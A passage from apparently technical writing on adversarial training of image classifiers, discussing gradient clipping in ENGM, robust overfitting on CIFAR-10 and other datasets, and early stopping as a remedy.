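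Shortening gradients also changes where training can settle. Suppose φ averages ten examples and depends on one parameter. If the gradient is 1 on nine examples and −9 on the tenth, the average is zero, so the point is stationary for φ. If each gradient's length is limited to 5, the average becomes 0.4 and training moves away from that point. The limit reduces the influence of the examples with the longest gradients, so the improvement in test accuracy doesn't show that ENGM minimizes φ more effectively.

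Much of ENGM's benefit appeared late in training. With the usual optimizer, accuracy under 20-step PGD peaked at 50.87% and ended at 44.15%. With ENGM, it peaked at 53.04% and fell much less. The exact size of that drop is unclear because the published table lists a final accuracy of 52.76%, which implies a relative drop of 0.5%, but gives the drop as 3.9%.

### When the robust loss falls but robustness gets worse

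The late drop in accuracy is robust overfitting, and it limits what convergence can achieve. Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and cut the learning rate after 100 epochs. The model's error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% soon afterwards, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout. Robust overfitting also occurred on other datasets.

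| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

In robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, the model gets worse on test images under the same attack it trained on, and a stronger attack on the training images wouldn't reveal the problem. One-step training that avoids a collapse can still overfit in this way. In Rice and colleagues' tests, the robust test error of such a model rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

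Early stopping was the most reliable remedy they found. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the model that scored highest. On a ResNet-18 this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% they could have reached by choosing the model on the test images. Weight penalties and several forms of data augmentation did no better on their own. Adding unlabelled images lowered the best error to 40.2%, but only when combined with early stopping.

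For the wide CIFAR-10 network, the best and final models differed by 8.2 points. Wang and colleagues' FOSC schedule gained 2.9 points on a similar network under 20-step PGD. When training stops can thus matter more than how accurate the training attack is. Comparing attacks by their final models can also be misleading, because an attack that reduces overfitting can appear to optimize better.

Minimizing φ more exactly wouldn't necessarily help. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that sufficiently large networks can have an arbitrarily small robust training error and still resist attacks on new data, if the data are clean enough and the classes are far enough apart for the attack radius. Their proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that gradient descent would find them. In Rice and colleagues' runs, training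 reached parameters with a low robust training loss but much worse test accuracy than the same networks had earlier in training.
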